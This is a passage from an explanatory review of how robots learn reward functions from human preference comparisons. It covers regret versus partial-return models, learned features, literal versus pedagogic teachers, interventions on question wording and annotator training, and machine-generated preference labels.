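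Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, each three steps long. They could choose either segment, call the two the same, or say they couldn't tell. Afterwards they took a test on the rules. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for low scores on the test and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

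The regret model described these answers better. Its cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). Roughly, the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. That is a modest improvement, and both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. The gap might be smaller for randomly chosen clips, because the researchers deliberately selected many pairs on which the two models disagreed.

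A more direct test gave the same result. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, so their choices depended on something that partial return leaves out.

The researchers also divided the answers into smaller sets and trained policies on each. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1:

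- With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were slightly better in almost every case.
- With about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. The advantage was statistically significant except in the smallest sets, which had about 18 answers each.

This comparison gave the partial return model an advantage. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it, because with the first batch alone its policies did worse than random driving.

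These results come from people who knew the rules, had driven the van on the same map, and had been told what to want. The researchers excluded 93 people, 65% of the total, who may be more like someone new to a robot. Excluding them makes sense in a test of how informed people judge, but the experiment can't show whether people judge by regret while they are still learning what a robot can do.

### Objectives that the answers cannot reveal

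Partial return can also fail when people judge by it perfectly. Knox and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, even an unlimited number of such judgements would not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

The gamble from earlier is one of their cases. A person who compares outcomes by partial return and never makes a mistake prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9 points instead of 11, so the learner can't tell the two situations apart. But with a prize of 9, the gamble would lose half a point on average, and the robot should play safe. Random errors would help, because the error rate shows how far apart two rewards are. If the person compares outcomes by regret instead, their answers differ between the two situations even when they make no mistakes.

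A second case is more common in practice. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so the robot can't learn from the comparisons whether it loses or gains a point with each step. This is harmless if the robot has a fixed amount of time. But if a run ends when the robot reaches its goal, a robot that gains a point for every step gets the most reward by never reaching it. Knox and colleagues report that this ruined the partial return model's results on such grid tasks until they added a workaround. The regret model avoids the problem because a person who thought each step earned a point would see reaching the goal as a mistake and would answer accordingly.

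Each model also learned from simulated people whose judgments followed that model exactly, on 100 randomly generated delivery maps. The regret model reached near-optimal policies more often with every amount of data, so answers based on regret seem to be more informative, as well as closer to what people do.

But calculating regret takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to know the best policy for every candidate reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated the calculation by reusing a stored set of policies, but their method was still slower than using partial return, and its training was unstable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a later method, contrastive preference learning (2023), which starts from the regret model but learns the policy directly. They add that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler and much existing research uses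 it.

### When the better score looks clumsy

People may also disagree with a robot's score because it leaves out something they care about. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) describe a method that starts from a designer's rough guess at the reward function and learns a correction from people's answers. To test it, they asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward from the simulator, to use as a tiebreaker.

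In some of the comparisons, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total score, even though they could see the score. Cao and colleagues explain that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. They don't report how often most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip.

Regret could explain part of this. An indirect movement wastes effort even if the arm collects a lot of reward along the way, as the delivery robot does when it goes after the coins. But the simulator's score for this task depends only on how far the window is open and how close the gripper is to the handle, not on how smoothly the arm moves. If the volunteers disliked clumsiness for its own sake, no preference model could derive their answers from that score.

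### Criteria the robot does not measure

If a robot lacks a criterion that people use, it will fit their answers with whatever features it has. In the can example, the person chooses the clean route 73% of the time, although it is a metre longer. A robot that measures only distance can fit these choices only by giving itself a bonus of 1 point for every metre, so it will then take the longest route it can find.

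A neural network that reads the robot's raw positions doesn't need a list of features, but it has to learn both the relevant features and their weights from the same answers. With few answers, it can easily learn a coincidental pattern, such as all the preferred runs passing on the left.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, separate the two jobs. Their example is a robot that carries coffee. On some days, a person wants it to keep the mug low in case it slips, and on others to keep it well clear of the dishes on the table. The preferred height changes, but height matters every time. The robot could therefore learn once which properties matter, then learn the weights for each person and task. The method has three steps:

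1. The robot shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most similar.
2. A neural network places the trajectories in an abstract space, as in CLEA, but here the person's answers decide which ones belong close together.
3. The robot learns a reward function over these positions from ordinary comparison queries.

The algorithm assumes that people will call two trajectories similar if they match in the ways that matter, even when the movements look different. For example, two runs might approach the table from opposite sides but both stay low and far from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues ask about three trajectories instead of two because people find it easier to say which two are most alike than to decide whether a single pair is similar.

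They first tested the method with a simulated person and a simulated arm with seven joints. Each trajectory had 2,037 numbers, but the person cared about only four properties: the arm's height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances to a laptop and to a human. The features learned from similarity answers matched these properties better than features learned without human input or from preferences about whole tasks. Reward functions built on the similarity-based features also worked better in new situations.

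In a study with real people, Bobu and colleagues pooled similarity answers from many participants to train one shared set of features. These features helped recover the participants' individual preferences. The improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than in the simulation. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the interface, which made the trajectories hard to analyse. Some participants also said they struggled to trade the properties off against each other.

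Three routes for the can show why. The first is 2 m long with a knock, the second is 2 m long without one, and the third is 3 m long without one. The second matches the first in length and the third in having no knock. To say which of the two it is more like, a person has to decide whether a knock makes more difference than an extra metre. That judgement is close to the preference the robot was supposed to learn later, so similarity questions don't entirely avoid the problem of unsettled criteria.

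They may even make an oversight more harmful. Someone who doesn't notice the knock will pair the first two routes because they look identical. The network learns to place those routes together, and the reward function can no longer distinguish a knock from a clean run. Even if the person later notices knocks and answers every comparison correctly, the robot lacks the feature it needs to learn from those answers. Because the features are shared, the same gap would affect other people too.

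Two newer methods, CLEA (2025) and that of Torne and colleagues (2026), can miss the same criterion. Someone who has never noticed a knock may not explore in a way that reveals it, and won't name it when asked for criteria.

### A more realistic model can teach the robot less

Trying to correct these errors by giving the robot a more realistic model of the person can make the robot's inferences less accurate, as *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows. The paper studies demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and the robot infers the objective from what they do.

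People who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently from usual. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is going about their business and doesn't mind either way takes the grass half the time and the pavement otherwise. Milli and Dragan call this person literal. A pedagogic person, who is trying to teach, always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

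Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started out undecided and assumes the person is literal, it should conclude that the grass is forbidden with probability two-thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have used it. But a literal person who is allowed on the grass still takes the pavement half the time, and the robot is then certain of something false.

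The opposite mistake, taking a teacher literally, is less serious because the robot only loses some of what it could have learned from each demonstration. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot making this mistake does at least as well, on average, as a robot that expects teaching from a person who is behaving literally. The proof assumes that the person's attempt to teach works at least as well with a literal robot as ordinary behaviour would.

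They then used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others were told that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that the learner's points would be added to their own.

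As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both learned from people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where people followed the theory exactly, expecting teaching gave a clear advantage, but this advantage disappeared with real people.

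The pedagogic model predicted behaviour better than the literal model did for 70% of the people who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the accuracy of the robot using the pedagogic model fell to 90%, while the literal robot was hardly affected. However, 90% would still have been better than the literal robot's result, so people must also have departed from the theory in ways the researchers didn't identify. A mixture of the two models predicted people's behaviour far better than either one alone, but giving it to the robot did not improve its inferences.

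One reason is that predicting answers and inferring objectives are different tasks. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine invented observations, which can be restated as answers about the two routes for the can. Suppose people who don't care about knocks choose the short route twice and say "about equal" once. People who do care choose the clean route four times and say "about equal" twice. One model predicts all these proportions correctly. Another wrongly predicts that people who care will say "about equal" two-thirds of the time.

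The first model predicts answers better. But suppose the robot assumes that both kinds of people are equally common and receives the answer "about equal". The first model gives even odds that the person cares about knocks. The second gives two-to-one odds in favor, which matches the data, since two of the three "about equal" answers came from people who care. The second model's error offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that both groups give equally many answers, so correcting only one of these errors would make the inference worse.

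People who answer comparison queries may also be trying to teach the robot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes against their own judgement. Someone who wants to stress that knocks are bad might choose the clean route 98% of the time instead of 73%. A learner that took these choices literally would estimate a penalty of 5 points per knock instead of 2. A learner that expected exaggeration would underestimate the penalty for people who don't exaggerate.

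Milli and Dragan's experiment doesn't show how large these errors would be with comparisons, or that a literal robot would be safer there. Simulations do show how much damage unexpected kinds of error can do. Cao and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press a button, using a teacher who answered 10% of questions wrongly, including easy ones on which the standard preference model expects few mistakes. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts, and in 2.3% when the teacher got 15% wrong. Adding a simple hand-written reward as a starting point raised these success rates to 98.8% and 46%, without any better theory of why the teacher made mistakes.

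Milli and Dragan suggest changing the human side instead. They argue that simpler robots might be better if people can teach them more easily.

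## Can people be led to answer as the algorithm assumes?

A designer who can't find an algorithm that fits people's answers could try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this, mostly on the delivery task that Knox and colleagues used. They showed people the quantity that a preference model relies on, trained them to judge by it, or changed only the wording of the question.

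The earlier coin example shows what they hoped to gain. In it, a person judged clips by regret, but the learner assumed partial return and so wrongly gave coins a negative value. If the designer could get this person to compare only the points earned within each clip, the same learner would find the coins' true value, without any change in what the person wants.

### A reward function supplied in advance

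Participants learned the task's reward function before judging any pairs of segments, so the researchers could work out what each preference model predicted for every pair and count how many answers matched. The figures below use versions of the models without random error, which always pick, for example, the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret. The researchers then gave the answers, but not the reward function, to a learner that assumed the same model, and counted how often it learned to drive near-optimally.

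| What the researchers changed | Target model | People with the change / control group | Matching answers, control group | Matching answers, with the change | Near-optimal behaviour, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
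| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| Wording, with chance in the task | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
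| Wording, with chance in the task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

### Numbers on the screen

In the first experiment, each person judged 35 to 50 pairs of segments by answering "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each segment's score (its partial return). Another saw the best score possible from the start, the best score possible given the van's moves, and the difference between them (the regret). The control group saw only the segments. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but many evidently did, since agreement with the target model rose by 27 percentage points for partial return and 20 for regret (p < 0.01 for both).

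All three groups had already seen these quantities while they practised driving, so the effect came from having the numbers in view when they chose. Even then, about a quarter of the answers contradicted the numbers.

The learned reward functions also improved, but for partial return the numbers may not be the only cause. Learning with that model requires pairs in which one segment reaches the end of the task early, because without them the data don't determine whether each step gains or loses points. Such pairs made up 46% of the partial return group's data but only 21% of the control group's.

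Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment only as a proof of concept. A program needs the reward function to calculate a segment's score, and in real use it has yet to learn that function. It could show scores from its current estimate instead, but that would be risky. If it had estimated the penalty for hitting a can as zero, it would show −2 for the route that hits a can and −3 for the route that doesn't, and a person who trusted the numbers would confirm the mistake.

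### Training people in the model

The second method doesn't need the reward function while people are answering. Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn. For two segments that start in the same place, the second quantity ranks them exactly as regret does. The training then had four steps:

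1. People calculated the quantities for a few segments, with feedback.
2. They judged six practice pairs without guidance.
3. They read an explanation with a worked example and judged six more, and the program told them whether each preference was correct.
4. They read how not to judge, for example by favouring the van that looked likely to score more later, and judged a last six with feedback.

Everyone then judged 50 new pairs without feedback. The researchers also changed the question for the trained groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained in partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" Answering the second question is practically addition, so anyone who adds correctly will conform to the model, whatever they prefer. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the new question.

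Agreement rose by 22 points for partial return and 7 for regret, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report both as significant (p < 0.01). But their tests assume that all the answers are independent, although each group's answers came from ten people. If answers from the same person correlate at only 0.1, fifty answers from each of ten people provide about as much evidence as 85 independent ones. The 22-point rise would still be clear, but the 7-point rise could easily be chance.

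The groups may also have differed in more than their training, because the researchers excluded a larger share of some groups than of others. Like Knox and colleagues, they excluded people who failed their checks, but they also replaced them. They removed nine of 19 people from the control group, nine of 19 from the partial return group, and one of 11 from the regret group.

Training people in regret led to better learned reward functions. Training them in partial return led to worse ones than the control group's, even though their answers fitted the assumed model far better. The researchers blame the pairs of segments, which they had mostly generated at random. Only 72 of the 500 pairs had a segment that ended early, which they think was too few for answers based on partial return to reveal the objective. When they added 50 suitable pairs with computer-generated answers, the partial return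 learner did better in every group. Even without those pairs, it had learned useful reward functions from the people trained in regret, although it assumed they were answering by partial return.

### Carrying the training over to a new task

A designer can tell people which practice answers are correct only if the practice task has a known reward function. So the realistic procedure is to train people on one task and question them about another. In the follow-up, people trained with the delivery van and then learned a second task with its own reward function, in which a spaceship flies to Earth through asteroid fields.

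Training in partial return carried over very well, and agreement reached 86%. Training in regret had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), participants rated how hard it was to focus at an average of 2.4 after training in regret and 1.2 after training in partial return (p < 0.05). People trained in regret also rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had learned, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return.

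An average of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so these people don't seem exhausted. The second rating suggests that they may instead have lacked a good conceptual model of the new task, since they had only just been introduced to the spaceship. People can add up the points in a clip without knowing the map, but to work out the highest possible final score, they need to know the best route from a given point. A day's rest between the two tasks would help if people were tired, but if they didn't know the map, they would need more practice at flying.

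The researchers also point out that people lean towards regret without any training, which leaves less room for improvement. Still, more than a quarter of the control group's answers didn't match the regret model. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of calculation, but have not yet tried it.

The learned reward function also improved after training in regret, even though the answers conformed no better than before, which is hard to explain if conformity causes the improvement. But the researchers judged the learned reward functions by eye from performance curves, and they drew each curve by dividing one group of ten people's answers in different ways. The difference could therefore be due to chance in who was in each group.

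### Changing only the question

The cheapest method is to reword the question. The researchers proposed candidates and chose between them by ranked-choice voting:

- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- To encourage judgements by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

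Agreement with partial return rose by 10 points (p < 0.05), while agreement with regret fell by one point. The paper's summary counts the regret result as a non-significant success because the cross-entropy loss moved slightly in the intended direction, but the safest reading of these figures is that the regret question had no effect. The partial return result is also uncertain. With the same correlation of 0.1 within each person's answers, a 10-point gap between two groups of nine would arise by chance about one time in five.

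A second wording experiment added tunnels to the map. A van that enters one comes out of a tunnel chosen at random, which is a good gamble far from the goal and a bad one close to it. Because outcomes now depend on chance, regret and change in expected return are no longer equivalent, so the researchers wrote a question for each. For change in expected return, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly increased agreement with the model it was written for, and the "start with" question instead shifted answers significantly towards regret. Designers should test their wording before collecting thousands of answers, since even the researchers who defined these models didn't predict its effect.

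The "start with" question improved the learned reward functions. The regret question improved them when the learner had many answers, but made no difference or made them worse when it had few.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking people to compare both outcomes and decisions. Comparing outcomes teaches a robot that winning a lottery is better than losing, while comparing decisions teaches it not to buy the ticket. A robot could learn more from both sets of answers than from either alone, provided each answer is labelled with the question asked. They leave this for future work.

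### Do the answers change, or what people want?

The researchers say that they change how people use their reward function to answer, without changing the function itself. This is plausible within the experiments, because the researchers gave people the reward function and tested them on the rules.

One rival explanation is that the interventions simply taught people the rules better. The paper argues that one group's answers would then have fitted both preference models best, which did not happen in the main experiments. It did happen in the tunnel experiment, where answers to the "start with" question fitted both models best. However, the two models in that experiment are closely related, so this is only weak evidence for the rival explanation.

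People's opinions of the training give the claim some support. The researchers asked how often participants agreed that the better path was the one with the higher taught quantity, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 after training in regret but 4.2 after training in partial return. The people trained in partial return had evidently followed the rule without adopting it. However, the researchers had also given them a settled objective to hold on to.

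Someone judging an unfamiliar robot arm has no such objective. If asked which run has the highest score so far, they first have to decide how many points to deduct for hitting a can. Asking about "better immediate outcomes" may draw their attention to the collision, while asking about "better decision-making" may draw it to whether the detour was sensible. If people construct their preferences when asked, as Slovic argues, the wording may influence which criterion they use. The transfer study doesn't settle this, because participants learned the new task's reward function as well.

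The two routes for the can would make a suitable test, because partial return and regret predict the same answers for them. If changing the question affects only how people express a fixed objective, the share who choose the clean route should therefore stay the same. If 73% chose the clean route under one wording and 27% under another, random error couldn't explain the reversal, because it only moves answers towards an even split. The wording would have changed what people noticed or what they cared about. Researchers could run this test without knowing anyone's reward function, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report nothing like it.

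### People who know that they are training a system

Participants may also adjust their answers without any prompting. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People who knew that their choices would train an AI changed how they played to teach it the behaviour they wanted. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In earlier work, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, the same researchers reported that people do this even when the training won't benefit them.

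This is not always a problem when teaching a robot. A person who would take the short route themselves but wants the robot to go round the can is right to choose the clean route, because the question is about the robot. The designer needs to know whether the person is reporting the route they would take or the route they want the robot to take, and the answer to a question such as "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't make that clear.

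More troublingly, Government Technology reports that participants who returned two or three days later played the same way, even though the experimenters told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI. The first session had taken only about five minutes. Either habit or a change in values could explain this, and splitting money is very different from judging clips of a robot. But the result shows that giving answers for a machine's benefit can alter what people do later. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned their participants only during the study, so they can't tell whether the eighteen practice pairs had a lasting effect on anyone.

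### Preference collection as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with questions that influence their own answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting preferences to train language models is partly survey research and partly content moderation, because the people who write the instructions decide in advance what counts as good behaviour. They concentrate on how developers select and instruct raters, and find current practice weak by the standards of survey research in several respects, including whether the questions measure the intended concept and whether anyone has defined the population the raters represent.

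Both complaints apply to the delivery experiments. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants in the first wording study, and they could not find a tenth person who passed in the regret group. The remaining participants represent people who understand the task well, but a household robot will also have to serve people who don't.

The trained groups show that an answer can be accurate without conveying the person's concept of a better path. Someone who correctly reports which path has the higher score so far has measured partial return perfectly, but may still say that the other path is better.

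In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether people's preferences stay the same over time and under different wordings of the same question, as genuine preferences should. In two sets of human ratings of language models' behaviour, they found that inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

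This check works only if the wordings are equivalent. "Better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are different criteria, so a person who answers differently under each may still have stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't detect people who understand the same word differently. One person may take "better decision-making" to mean a quick route and another a careful one. Each could answer consistently, and a learner that pooled their answers would fit a compromise that neither of them holds. To find the difference, a researcher would have to ask them what they took the question to mean.

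### Letting a machine answer

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can take the person's place. It receives two clips and a written instruction, then chooses which run it rates as better. It can label millions of pairs without tiring.

The labels still depend on somebody's criteria. In *Robometer* (2026), those criteria come from the researchers who wrote its rules. When a vision-language model provides the labels, the criteria are harder to trace, because they depend on the instruction and on what the model learned from its training data, which may include the judgements of raters who have never seen the robot. In *MAPLE* (2025), the language model only filters the questions, and the person still states the preference.

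Machine-made labels can implicitly favour one criterion, as an example from language data shows. *Helpful or Safe?* uses three other models to rescore 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference labels produced by a language model. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a third, which scores safety, agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance (p = 0.033). The paper concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal measure of quality. Labels for robot clips could contain a similar trade-off between speed and care.

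A machine's consistency can make such a trade-off more extreme. Suppose a vision-language model chooses the clean route for the can 98% of the time, like the person who exaggerated to teach the robot. The robot will then go nearly 5 m out of its way to avoid a knock, although its owner would want it to go no more than 2 m. More labels from the same model would narrow the learner's estimate around the wrong penalty.

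Researchers can check for this by comparing the machine's answers with people's. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) does so for interface design, with data from 2,073 people and 78 tasks taken from real studies. In robotics, this comparison can mislead if people label the clips before they have noticed the knocks, because the answers of a machine that ignores knocks will match theirs. And once the machine does all the labelling, the person who will live with the robot no longer watches the clips, so they lose the chance to discover that they mind the knocks.
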